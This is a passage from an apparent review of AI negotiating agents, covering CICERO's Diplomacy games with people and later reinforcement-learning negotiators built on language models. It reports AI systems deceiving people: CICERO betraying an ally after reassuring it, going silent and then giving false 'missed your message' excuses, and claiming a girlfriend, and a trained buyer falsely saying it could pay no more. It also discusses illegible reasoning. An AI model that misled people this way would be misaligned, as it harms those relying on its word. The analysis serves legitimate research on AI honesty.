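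None of these experiments varied the anchor strength, λ. Jacob and colleagues had done so in no-press Diplomacy, where a mild penalty made the agent both stronger and more humanlike, but nobody reports the same test in games with messages. The imitation agent roughly indicates how an agent with a very large λ would perform, since both would copy people, and it scored only 4.5% against six CICEROs. There is no corresponding result for an agent with no penalty.

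That result would be especially informative because the anchor has a larger role in CICERO than in no-press play. It is the only part of the move planner that takes messages as input. If λ were zero, the conversation could still influence which moves the search considered, but not the probability it assigned to each, and England's promise to leave the Channel would have almost no effect. The closest available comparison is between the two silent agents in the table. Against imitation agents, the one that took other players' messages into account scored 13.7% and the one that ignored them scored 10.8%, a difference of less than twice its standard error.

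## What CICERO's games with people showed

Games between programs are a poor test of CICERO's messages. People notice nonsensical messages and remember who broke a promise. CICERO has played two main sets of games with people. In 2022, Meta's team entered it in an online league without telling the other players. Outside researchers later ran 24 games in which everyone knew a bot was present.

### The 2022 league

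Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues entered CICERO in 40 games of a league on webDiplomacy. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and games stopped at the end of game year 1908, which kept them to about two hours. Players could not see each other's usernames. CICERO faced 82 different people and averaged 25.8% of the score, while its opponents averaged 12.4%.

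The scores in a game add up to 100%, so each of these two averages determines the other, and it is more useful to compare CICERO's average with an even share of 14.3%. In the earlier no-press tournament, averages over 50 games had standard errors of 3 to 4 points. If CICERO's results varied about as much, its lead of 11.5 points over an even share is unlikely to be luck.

CICERO ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league against 20 other participants. Each player could play up to six tournament games and only their best three counted, which favoured those who played often. Only six participants played five or more.

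CICERO's score doesn't measure how much its messages contributed. Diplodocus averaged 26% to 27% against people in games without messages. The players and rules were different, so the comparison is rough, but good planning with human-compatible moves can evidently earn a score like CICERO's when nobody can send messages. In CICERO's league everyone else could send them, and a silent player might have done much worse.

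### Playing without disclosure and against the clock

No message during the 40 games suggested that anyone thought they were playing with an AI. After one game, a player said in chat that one of CICERO's accounts might be a bot, but the suspicion didn't spread.

Bakhtin and colleagues did not identify CICERO to the other players because they wanted to know whether it could pass as human, and because they expected people to treat a known bot differently. In their earlier no-press experiments, several players said they had tried to work out which player was the agent so that they could attack it. The website told users that it took part in AI research, and the team told the players about CICERO afterwards and asked for consent to publish their conversations.

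Not telling players about CICERO made its score a fairer measure of its play, but it also made the games much weaker evidence that CICERO can pass as human, because nobody had asked the players to look for a bot. A player managing six conversations in five minutes has little reason to wonder whether an odd reply came from a machine. The score also applies only to an agent that people take for a person, so it doesn't show how they would treat a negotiator that discloses that it is an AI.

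The short turns probably helped CICERO too. Bakhtin and colleagues suspected that its mistakes went unnoticed partly because of the time pressure and partly because people make similar mistakes. They expected slower formats, where players negotiate in more detail, to be harder for CICERO. CICERO also didn't have to type the 5,277 messages it sent in the league.

### Twenty-four games with players who knew

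Wongkamjan and colleagues told players in advance that they would face a computer. The researchers recruited people from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each game had two to four people, and copies of CICERO took the remaining seats. Turns lasted ten minutes, and games typically ended after 14 movement turns.

The researchers collected information that the league had not. Before each round of negotiation, people entered the orders they planned to give. They marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as true or a lie. They also guessed which other players were human.

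Wongkamjan and colleagues regard CICERO's 20 wins in 24 games as strong evidence of superhuman strategy. However, copies of CICERO held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. Twenty wins is clearly more than that, but much less impressive than 20 wins would be with only one copy in each game.

Final supply centres give a better comparison because they can be compared country by country. CICERO averaged more centres than people did with each of the seven countries. The gap was widest for Austria (7.9 centres against 1.0) and Turkey (6.9 against 1.1), and very small for Italy (4.1 against 3.9). Some averages come from very few games, since people played England only five times. The people also faced several copies of one program, and those copies may have predicted one another easily. These games support the league's finding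 that CICERO plays well, but they don't measure how one CICERO does among six people who know about it.

### Could people tell which players were CICERO?

Wongkamjan and colleagues scored people's guesses about which players were bots with an F-score, which combines the proportion of accused players who were bots and the proportion of bots that people identified. A perfect score is 1. The average was 0.58 after the first movement turn and 0.81 by the end of the game. First-time players reached 0.77, and those who had played CICERO before did better. The researchers conclude that people can identify CICERO reliably, though not perfectly.

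The final figure is less impressive than it looks because about two-thirds of each person's opponents were copies of CICERO. Someone who called all six opponents bots would find every bot and be right about two-thirds of the time. If the F-score counts "bot" as the positive class, this guess would score 2 × 0.67 × 1 / 1.67, or about 0.8. The rise during the game and the better results of returning players suggest that people learned something from CICERO's play, but players agreed with the statement "I am able to identify all AIs" in only about 12 of 42 survey responses.

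Neither set of games settles whether CICERO can pass as human. League players weren't looking for a bot, and players in the later games could do well by suspecting everybody. A more informative test would put one CICERO among six people who have been told to find it.

### Persuasion

To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues compared the orders each player finally gave with those the player had planned before negotiating. They counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient carried out the suggested move and had not already planned it. For example, if Germany planned to enter the North Sea but went to Sweden after England suggested that move, this counted as England persuading Germany.

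Researchers trained a program to convert thousands of English messages into structured descriptions of the moves being discussed. A second program compared those moves with the players' orders to find successful persuasion and broken commitments. They counted a commitment as broken when a player agreed to a move and then didn't make it.

| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
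|---|---|---|
| CICERO to a person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to CICERO | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People and CICERO both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages, but people succeeded with other people about twice as often as CICERO did. Based on message counts, CICERO made roughly 560 attempts and people made 180, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the difference. The detector used to identify persuasion attempts was fairly accurate. Checked against expert judgements, 81% of the cases it flagged were right, and it found 72% of the real ones.

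One possible cause of the gap is that CICERO argues badly, since its planner chooses moves and not arguments. Another is that people discounted advice from a player they thought was a bot, in which case the same messages would have worked better in the league.

The third cause is that CICERO suggests only moves it already considers fairly likely for the recipient, so it will often suggest something the person was going to do anyway. If the researchers counted those suggestions as attempts, none could succeed, since success required a change of plan. A lower rate would then partly reflect CICERO's restriction to proposals that people find natural.

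CICERO could change a player's mind. In a test game against one of the researchers, it played France, refused to let Turkey have Tunis, and suggested that Turkey take Serbia and Rome instead. When Turkey called those targets impossible, CICERO listed the fleet moves that would reach Rome, and Turkey conceded that CICERO was right. Bakhtin and colleagues chose this example to show successful negotiation, so it doesn't indicate how often such exchanges happened.

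### Broken promises and suspected lies

CICERO broke commitments to people in 53 of 6,960 messages, about half the rate at which people broke commitments to one another (35 of 2,276). This comparison is much less reliable than the one for persuasion because the detector used to count broken commitments had a precision of only 0.51. In a check of 4,792 messages, it caught 20 of the 28 broken commitments that experts found and raised 19 false alarms.

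Many of the errors came from translating English into moves. In one case, Turkey offered Italy a deal if Italy's army retreated from Serbia to Budapest. Italy said it would do that if the army was dislodged, but the program recorded a promise to move to Serbia. Short replies such as "Sure" also caused false alarms. People and CICERO write differently, so the errors may not have affected both equally, and there is no simple way to correct the rates.

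The detector also missed promises that didn't mention particular moves. One person, playing Italy, told CICERO, which was playing Turkey, that they were open to working together against Austria. They then deceived CICERO, but no single order contradicted what they had said.

The rates are also hard to compare because they count broken commitments per message, including messages that promised nothing, and each copy of CICERO sent about 205 messages per game while each person sent about 107. Per game, each copy broke about 1.3 commitments and each person about 1.4. It is therefore safer to say that CICERO broke specific promises about as often as people did, or somewhat less often, than to call it twice as honest.

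People nevertheless trusted CICERO less. They thought 14.4% of its messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. These suspicions were almost useless for identifying actual lies. In a sample of games that experts reviewed, people had marked 289 incoming messages as lies, and the experts agreed about only five.

Some of that distrust probably came from knowing that a bot was present. Some may have come from CICERO's mistakes, since a message that contradicts the board or an earlier message can look like an attempt to mislead. The survey also suggests that people found CICERO harder to work with than other players. In about half of the 42 responses, players disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, compared with just under a third for plans with other players. Although CICERO wrote in ordinary English, players agreed in only seven responses that the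 AIs communicated transparently, compared with 19 for people.

People were also more likely to lie to CICERO than to each other. They marked 273 of their messages to CICERO as lies, compared with 45 of their messages to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages people sent. But people sent more than twice as many messages to CICERO as to one another, so it is fairer to divide each count by the number of messages sent to that kind of player. This gives 5.3% and 2.0%, which is still a large difference. The researchers suggest that people lied more to CICERO because they believed it wouldn't hold a grudge.

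### What the CICERO-only games can't measure

Wongkamjan and colleagues also conclude that CICERO wins through strategy and that communication contributes little. Part of their evidence is the 180 CICERO-only games described earlier, in which the best messages added only about 0.2 supply centres, while playing France instead of Russia, the median country, added 2.8.

This ratio is of little use for judging strategy, because it compares the benefit of good messages with the luck of being assigned a good country, and the researchers assigned countries at random. The estimate for messages is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9 centres. An average player ends with just under five centres, so a gain of 0.9 would be substantial.

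The larger problem is that every player was CICERO. The copies had the same planner and the same model of human play, so they could predict one another fairly well without talking. They were also hard to persuade, as the 7.0% success rate in the other games confirms. People don't know CICERO's plans unless it tells them, and they may turn against a neighbour who never writes or who sends nonsense. Language could be worth much more than 0.2 centres with human partners, and these games would not show it.

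To measure that value, researchers would have to restrict CICERO's messages in games with people. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned five to ten games in which CICERO could send only information about moves. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which introduces a way to test any language model on the full game, cites their existing result as a sign that specialised training in communication may matter less than people had thought. The evidence supports this conclusion for games among copies of CICERO, but barely supports it for games with people.

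### "Largely honest and helpful"

People disagree most sharply about CICERO's honesty. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled its dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". In the December 2022 Reddit discussion, MetaAI_Official said that CICERO did not intentionally lie, but might not follow through on what it had discussed because it could change its mind.

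Andrew Goff, an expert player on the team, said in Vice's *Meta’s Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that CICERO performed better when it didn't lie, even if that meant telling a player that it was about to attack them. He added that it tended not to volunteer information but would usually answer a direct question honestly. He gave no figures for these claims.

Peter Park, then a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, thought the sentence in the CICERO paper sounded "suspiciously rosy and overconfident", according to Aron in *AI already ‘skilled’ at deception; should we be worried?*. Well-timed betrayal is a large part of Diplomacy, and CICERO had done very well at the game. Park and several colleagues went through the game records Meta had published and reported their findings in the survey *AI Deception*.

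In a summary of that survey, Park, Goldstein and colleagues call CICERO "an expert liar". Their main example comes from a game in which CICERO played France:

1. CICERO discussed with Germany a plan to move into the North Sea against England.
2. It then told England that it would help defend the North Sea if anyone invaded.
3. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack.

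CICERO wrote to Germany that England "thinks I'm supporting him". Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because CICERO approached England only after it had planned the attack with Germany. CICERO won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

They also found that CICERO once stopped responding for a while and then made up an excuse for its absence. In The Conversation article *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, members of the same group describe this as pretending to be a human with a girlfriend.

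### How a sincere promise can end in betrayal

CICERO replans whenever it sends or receives a message, and this process doesn't record promises as binding. A promise gives the promised move only a small advantage in later planning, through the model of human play.

Suppose CICERO, playing France, can support England or join a German attack on it. At first, supporting England has an expected score of 20.0% and attacking has 19.5%, so CICERO plans to give support and says so. After this conversation, the human model assigns support ten times the probability of an attack. At CICERO's usual anchor strength, that ratio adds the equivalent of about 0.7 percentage points of score in favor of support.

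Germany then writes to offer its help, and the expected score from attacking rises to 21.5%. The attack is now better by 1.5 points, more than the 0.7 points in favour of keeping the promise, so CICERO changes its plan. The message to England was true when CICERO sent it. But England still expects support, and CICERO has no rule requiring it to correct a promise it has dropped.

CICERO may also stay silent, because its value filter tends to remove messages that would reveal a planned attack. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop CICERO. He says that CICERO often stopped writing to a player it had decided to betray, because the filter had rejected every candidate message. In the published design, that filter drops only three of eight candidates, so other filters or the rules on when to write probably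 contributed too.

According to Zijlstra, CICERO often began the next turn with an apology such as "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time" and claimed that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Players often accepted this as an honest mistake and kept cooperating, unless CICERO had already used the excuse on them. But CICERO reads each message when it arrives and replans, so the excuse was false. Zijlstra thinks it came from the training data, in which people often say this after a silence.

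CICERO's safeguards were not designed to catch a falsehood like this one. Intents cover planned moves, not explanations of past moves or claims about who is writing, so neither the excuse about the missed message nor the story about a girlfriend contradicted a plan. In both cases the language model wrote what a person might write in that situation, as it had learned to do.

### Was the North Sea case a lie?

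Park and colleagues show that CICERO discussed the attack with Germany before it reassured England. That order doesn't establish what CICERO was planning when it wrote to England. It may have switched to defending England during that conversation and then switched back when it returned to Germany. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, accepts that this is technically possible but calls it an absurd way to think about deception. It argues that an agent's internal state matters much less if its messages and moves look deceptive and ruin another player.

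The language model is another possible explanation. When it wrote to one player, its input included CICERO's conversations with all the others, which is how CICERO could tell Germany what England believed. It was also trained on thousands of human games, and human players often reassure a victim while plotting with someone else. It could have reproduced that pattern even though the planner never chose it. Intents and filters reduce such contradictions but don't eliminate them.

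A record of the orders CICERO was planning when it wrote to England would help decide between these explanations. If it was planning to defend England, the plan changed after the message. If it was planning to attack, the message contradicted the plan and the safeguard failed. Neither would be a scheme in the usual sense, because the planner doesn't account for how a message will affect later turns. The outcome for England is the same in both cases, as it was for people who faced the 2017 agents' bluffs.

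The two sides also define honesty differently. For Meta's team, a message is honest if it matches CICERO's plan when CICERO sends it. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than truth, whether or not the system has anything like an intention. Wongkamjan and colleagues similarly count it as deceptive when a player drops a promised plan without saying so, because the other player is still relying on the promise.

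"Largely honest" reasonably describes how often CICERO's moves matched the ones it had promised. In the later games, a detector found few broken commitments, even though it raised many false alarms. But the phrase conveys poorly what it was like to be CICERO's ally, because a player could receive a sincere promise, then silence, then an attack and a false apology. Mike Lewis, who had also worked on the 2017 agents, overstated CICERO's honesty when he tweeted, as quoted in The Conversation, that it would "never intentionally backstab". Park and colleagues base "expert liar" on selected examples, which prove that CICERO misled people, sometimes to great effect, but don't show how often.

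CICERO's KL penalty keeps its moves close to what people do, which includes betraying allies, and was not meant to prevent any of this. Diplodocus, which had a similar penalty but couldn't send messages, once misled Zijlstra through its moves. Playing Italy, it entered one of Austria's home centres early, which players usually take as an act of war. It then repeatedly gave Zijlstra's Austrian units support they didn't need, a common way to propose an alliance. When Zijlstra began to cooperate and left some territory exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

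*Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses CICERO's reward model, which estimates how much a set of moves is worth, to protect people by flagging proposals that are likely to be deceptive. The check relies on how the proposed moves would affect each side, so it could catch a harmful offer even if the message is friendly and fluent. It would not catch CICERO's false apologies, because they did not propose any moves.

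## Negotiators built from large language models

CICERO's language model learned to negotiate from millions of messages between Diplomacy players. Large language models now start with far more human writing, but training one to bargain may still need an anchor policy that keeps pulling it back toward human behaviour throughout training. Pretraining, the initial training on a vast body of text, only determines where the model starts. When Bakhtin and colleagues started Diplomacy self-play from networks trained on human games, this only delayed the drift away from human play.

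### GPT-3.5 plays Deal or No Deal

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, tried self-play with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the 2017 game about books, hats and balls. They used no KL penalty and, in their main runs, no human negotiations. The model received only the rules and the state of the game. They repeated these steps up to ten times:

1. Two copies of the model play 500 games. Each game gives two records, one from each player's side.
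2. The program calculates the average score and keeps the records that beat it.
3. Further training makes the model imitate the records that remain.

The score decides which conversations the model copies, but it never gives credit to a particular word.

The researchers also varied how far the players' interests conflicted. Each player's reward was its own points plus w times the other player's. Setting w to 0 gives the original game, which they call semi-competitive. With w at 1, the players each receive the sum of their points, which can reach 19. With w at −1, any gain for one player is an equal loss for the other.

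They then recruited 60 workers on Mechanical Turk, who earned a bonus of 20 cents per point, and collected 1,175 games between people and models.

| | Semi-competitive: before | Semi-competitive: after | Cooperative: before | Cooperative: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with its own copy | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Score with people | 0.8 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Agreements with its own copy | 6.8% | 96.4% | 6.8% | 91.0% |
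| Agreements with people | 13.3% | 76.5% | 32.7% | 64.0% |
| Pareto-optimal games with people | 8.9% | 49.0% | 16.3% | 38.0% |

The agreement and Pareto rates are for the model after ten rounds. By then, its score with people in the cooperative game had already peaked and begun to fall.

Almost all of the improvement came from reaching agreement more often, rather than from bargaining better. Untrained GPT-3.5 invented items, lost track of its own point values and submitted proposals in the wrong format. In 22% of cooperative games it made five errors in a row, which ended the game. After self-play, fewer than 1% of games contained an error. In semi-competitive games with people, dividing the score by the agreement rate gives roughly 6 points per deal both before and after training. When Liao and colleagues left out the failed games, scores with people had almost no correlation with the number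 of training rounds (−0.04).

The average of 4.9 also falls between the scores of Facebook's two 2017 agents. With people, the imitation agent averaged 4.7 and the agent with rollouts averaged 5.2. Seven years of progress in language models had not by itself produced a better negotiator, though the comparison is rough because the workers and their pay were different.

Training on human negotiations still helped. After the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 300 successful human games from the 2017 data, it averaged 4.8 with people before any self-play, about as much as ten rounds of self-play had achieved. Two rounds of self-play then raised the average to 5.7. Conversations written by GPT-4, a stronger model, were a less reliable substitute. The average rose from 4.2 to 5.8 after two rounds, then fell to 3.6 after the third. These large swings suggest that the averages are noisy, so the peaks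 of 5.7 and 5.8 are best treated as equal.

### Why the English held up

The trained model kept writing English that people could negotiate in, although the method did not penalise it for departing from human usage. Liao and colleagues suggest three reasons. Ten rounds may be too few for a model to overfit to its own copy. A stronger language model may resist the harmful effects of self-play. Finally, a model trained on text by many people may behave somewhat like a population of different partners, which would make self-play less narrow.

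They didn't test these explanations against one another. The decline in the cooperative game fits the first explanation, since overfitting seems to have started before the tenth round. But the number of games can't be the full explanation, because ten rounds of 500 games is 5,000 games, more than the 4,086 negotiations in Facebook's training.

The filtering probably helped too. If the filter kept a fraction f of the conversations and the model learned to reproduce the kept ones exactly, the distribution of whole conversations would shift by ln(1/f) nats in that round. Keeping half gives a shift of about 0.69 nats, spread over every word in the conversation. The first round is the most selective, because at most 6.8% of games could score anything, and even then the shift is about 2.7 nats. REINFORCE, which Facebook used in 2017, has no such limit. Filtering also resembles choosing among a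 frozen model's sentences, since in each round the model can only copy conversations it could already write.

In the semi-competitive game, conversations became shorter and the vocabulary shrank. The researchers think that long arguments tended to go off course and end without a deal, so the filter removed them. In the cooperative game, conversations became much longer and the vocabulary held steady or grew, probably because partners with a shared reward benefit from telling each other everything. But people sometimes didn't read the long messages in full and then entered proposals that didn't match.

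Messages also became more accurate. GPT-4 checked whether each message lied about an item's value, proposed an impossible division or contradicted what the players had agreed. The share of messages with any of these faults fell from 27% to 6% in the semi-competitive game and from 24% to 4% in the cooperative one. GPT-4's judgements matched the researchers' on 92 of 100 messages. Liao and colleagues contrast this with the deception that appeared in 2017. But their measure combines lies with confusion, which was common at the start, and it covers only games between copies of the model. It would also miss feigned interest in a worthless item if the player never states a false value.

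### Strict competition

Self-play failed in the strictly competitive game, although in theory it should work best there. Copies of the model learned to reach agreements with each other, but they did no better against GPT-4, and in early tests they routinely failed to reach agreements with people.

Under strict competition, the players have little to agree about. The human conversation that ended 8 to 4 would have given the first player +4 and the second −4, and the second player could have scored 0 by refusing. In any unequal division, the player who gets less would do better to refuse, so talking can't help either player if neither makes mistakes. Few games had a positive score, so the researchers had to let the filter also keep agreements worth zero. The model was then learning mainly how to agree with a copy of itself. Ten rounds of filtering also don't meet the conditions under which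 theory guarantees good play.

### Training for profit without a penalty

Most negotiators of 2026 are trained by adjusting the model directly to increase its reward. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model holds several conversations from the same starting point. Training then makes the words in the higher-scoring conversations more likely and the words in the rest less likely. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) uses GRPO because bargaining results depend heavily on the situation. A buyer with a tight budget will score poorly however well it bargains, so it makes sense to compare its conversations only with others held on the same budget.

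Researchers who train this way often leave out the KL penalty. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), which trains models to settle differences between assigned personas, sets the penalty's weight to zero because earlier work found that the penalty can restrict exploration. In *Lecture 10*, from a course on training language models, Lambert likewise distinguishes training on rewards that a program can check from training on human preferences, where the penalty is standard.

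The most striking result without a penalty comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters on real product listings from Amazon, using no human negotiations. A frozen copy of the same model played the seller, and the program blocked any sale below the seller's cost. When a profitable deal was possible, the buyer's reward was the share of the available gain that it captured:

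R = (budget − price) / (budget − cost)

Walking away scored 0, and offering more than the budget or breaking the format scored −1. Over about 30,000 negotiations, the buyer's average reward on unseen products rose from 0.01 to 0.77. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with its reasoning set high, scored 0.40 as the buyer. Against a GPT-5.4 seller, the trained buyer scored 0.41 and a GPT-5.4 buyer scored 0.18, although the trained buyer closed fewer deals (75% compared with 91%).

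The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, which soon led to deadlock. It then raised them slightly, and more negotiations ended in deals again. In the second half of training, it lowered its opening offers again without losing deals. Liu and colleagues attribute this last stage to the buyer becoming more persuasive.

In one of their examples, a cologne was listed at $70, the buyer's budget was $56, and the seller's cost was $23.24. As the buyer, the untrained model opened at $50 and soon paid the full $56, for a reward of zero. The trained model opened at $10, moved to $25 and then $30, and told the seller, "I can go no higher. That's my best offer." It got the cologne at that price, for a reward of about 0.79.

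The sentence is clear English, but it is false because the buyer could have paid $26 more. A KL penalty would hardly have discouraged it, since people often say this when they haggle. Liu and colleagues support their account of the language with transcripts like this one and don't measure readability. The transcripts also can't show whether a model seller conceded because of persuasion or tough offers, since each message came with a formal offer that the seller could read. Miceli-Barone and colleagues separated the two effects in their own game by suppressing the messages.

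The same design may explain why the messages stayed in English without a penalty for drifting from it. The seller was frozen, like Facebook's practice partner in 2017, and the formal offer stated the price, so a private code would have had little advantage over English.

### A penalty too weak to notice

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04 to keep each model close to its untrained version. They too used no human negotiations. They trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 to sell under contracts with seven to ten terms, practising against two GPT models. They tested each seller in 1,152 negotiations, half with a newer GPT model and half with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. A deal scored between 0 and 1 for the seller, and a failure scored −0.3.

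Training raised the score of the 12-billion-parameter seller from 0.525 to as much as 0.601, compared with 0.515 for Claude Sonnet 5 in the same role. With the smallest training steps, the two larger sellers mostly gained at the buyer's expense, and the combined value of the deals hardly changed. Tabacof and Joglekar note a different trade-off in the bilateral trade study, where reward training restored the rate of deals but reduced the gain from them.

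The experiment shows what can happen under a penalty, but it doesn't test the penalty itself because every seller had the same penalty weight. The table compares the smallest model before training, after training with moderate steps, and after training with steps about three times as large.

| Smallest seller | KL from the untrained model | Score | Deals | Messages opening "I appreciate" | Score with GPT minus score with Claude |
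|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 0.422 | 93.9% | 16.1% | 0.051 |
| Moderate steps | 0.047 | 0.460 | 94.8% | 17.5% | 0.032 |
| Large steps | 0.313 | 0.473 | 87.6% | 53.4% | 0.175 |

The seller trained with large steps had the highest average score, but 92% of its messages contained stray brackets from its formal offers, and some included unfilled blanks such as "[mention your specialty]". When it failed to get a deal, it repeated much the same refusal for all twelve of its turns. Its score rose by 0.112 against the GPT buyer and not at all against Claude. As in 2017, the seller had learned to negotiate with its practice partners, but the skill didn't carry over to a different kind of buyer.

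The penalty failed to prevent this partly because it was small. Raising the probability that a message opens with "I appreciate" from 16.1% to 53.4% by itself adds about 0.37 nats of divergence per message, which at a weight of 0.04 gives a penalty of 0.015. GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so each word in a good conversation typically receives a credit of around 1, and a penalty of 0.015 for a whole message makes almost no difference.

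Divergence was also a poor measure of the damage. The largest model, trained with moderate steps, diverged further from its starting point than the seller in the last row (0.437 compared with 0.313), yet it passed all four checks that Tabacof and Joglekar had set in advance. It closed every deal, and its messages contained no stray code. But it had become more repetitive, with 30% of its messages starting with the same three words, compared with 14% for the same model trained in smaller steps for longer.

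Some of this repetition may come from the penalised objective itself. GX-Chen et al. (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the objective reduces diversity whichever algorithm optimises it. Under the formula behind piKL, if two opening phrases are equally common among people and one leads to deals worth 0.1 more, the ideal policy at λ = 0.04 uses that phrase about 12 times as often as the other. A stronger penalty would preserve more variety but would also limit how much the agent's bargaining could improve. GX-Chen et al. instead rescale the rewards so that the model spreads its probability over all the high-scoring options.

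The evidence on varying the penalty comes from outside negotiation. *GUI-Libra* (2026) trained models to operate software by reading the screen, some with no penalty and some with a weight of 0.005. The small penalty barely changed the training reward but made the gains more reliable. Without it, performance on separate tests got worse while the training reward kept rising. The smallest Gemma seller had a similar problem even with a penalty, so a bargaining agent might need a larger weight, more varied partners or both.

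### Language models at the Diplomacy board

Language models can now play Diplomacy with messages without fine-tuning. *Democratizing Diplomacy* gives them a written description of the board, refined until a model with 24 billion parameters could reliably finish a game. Larger models played best, and smaller ones played adequately. Because the models weren't fine-tuned, no game reward pulled their language away from ordinary English, and they needed no KL penalty. Pretraining can evidently replace much of the human game data behind CICERO's language model, at least for producing messages that make sense in the game. Finishing a game doesn't show whether people would find these models as good to negotiate with as CICERO.

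Pretraining helped less with choosing moves. Before Xu and colleagues trained their no-press agent, DipLLM, it gave low probabilities to important opening moves for England and preferred weaker ones. Training it to choose a whole set of orders at once improved its play against six copies of DipNet very little, while training it to choose orders one unit at a time improved its play much more. DipLLM writes no messages, so Xu and colleagues could not check its language.

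These two systems divide the work much as CICERO did. Ordinary text contains many examples of polite alliance proposals, but comparatively few records of the moves that players with armies in Holland and Kiel then made. A designer who wants human-compatible moves therefore still needs a source of them, even when the language model can already write the messages.

### Reasoning that nobody has to read

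A negotiator will usually get a worse deal if its partner can't follow its messages. Many language models also write private reasoning before they answer. The buyer in Liu and colleagues' study did this, and the program deleted the reasoning before passing the message to the seller. A reward for the final result doesn't depend on whether anyone could understand this reasoning, so private reasoning is a harder test of pretraining as an anchor than messages are.

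The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into this problem with its reasoning models, which mixed languages while being trained to give correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an added reward for keeping the reasoning in one language and tests it on a model with 7 billion parameters. Language consistency gradually worsened during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. The reward left performance on mathematics about the same and slightly lowered performance on coding.

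The model in this test had already learned from pretraining and from examples of well-written reasoning, but this human-like start did not prevent drift. A direct reward did, with a small drawback. The reward protects only one aspect of readability, since reasoning can be entirely in English and still make no sense. Mixing languages also isn't necessarily drift because, as Sullivan and Koller point out, bilingual people do it too.

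Pretraining does pull a model back towards what it read most, though this is not always useful. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that as GRPO training continued, reasoning in other languages reverted to the language that had dominated the model's pretraining, which may not be the user's language. Performance in languages with little training text suffered badly.

The contrast between private reasoning and public text can appear within a single response. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that QwQ and DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. Claude models were more legible. Some of the nonsense may depend on how a provider runs a model, so the rates are uncertain. Still, the coherent answers show that these models could write ordinary language and used it in the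 part meant for a reader.

Sullivan and Koller (2026) made the most direct measurement of readability. They cut each piece of reasoning off at ten points, hid the question, and had other models guess the final answer from what remained. They treated reasoning as more readable when the guesses were more accurate. They compared reward training with imitation, so their results don't isolate the effect of removing a KL penalty. *GUI-Libra* removed the penalty but measured task success instead of readability.

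Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when a model has to discover new behaviour, and that reward training otherwise just brings out what the model can already do. The Llama and Gemma models, which drifted, could hardly solve the problems before training. The Qwen model did not drift, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving its answer. Their explanation also fits the negotiators.

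GPT-3.5 improved at Deal or No Deal mostly by learning to follow the rules and finish its games, and it hardly learned to bargain. If this explanation is right, its readable English is weak evidence that pretraining would keep a negotiator's English readable while it learned tactics that people don't use. The 30-billion-parameter buyer is a somewhat better test, because its bargaining changed a lot. But the tactics it learned, opening low and claiming to have reached its limit, are old human ones that the model had surely read about.
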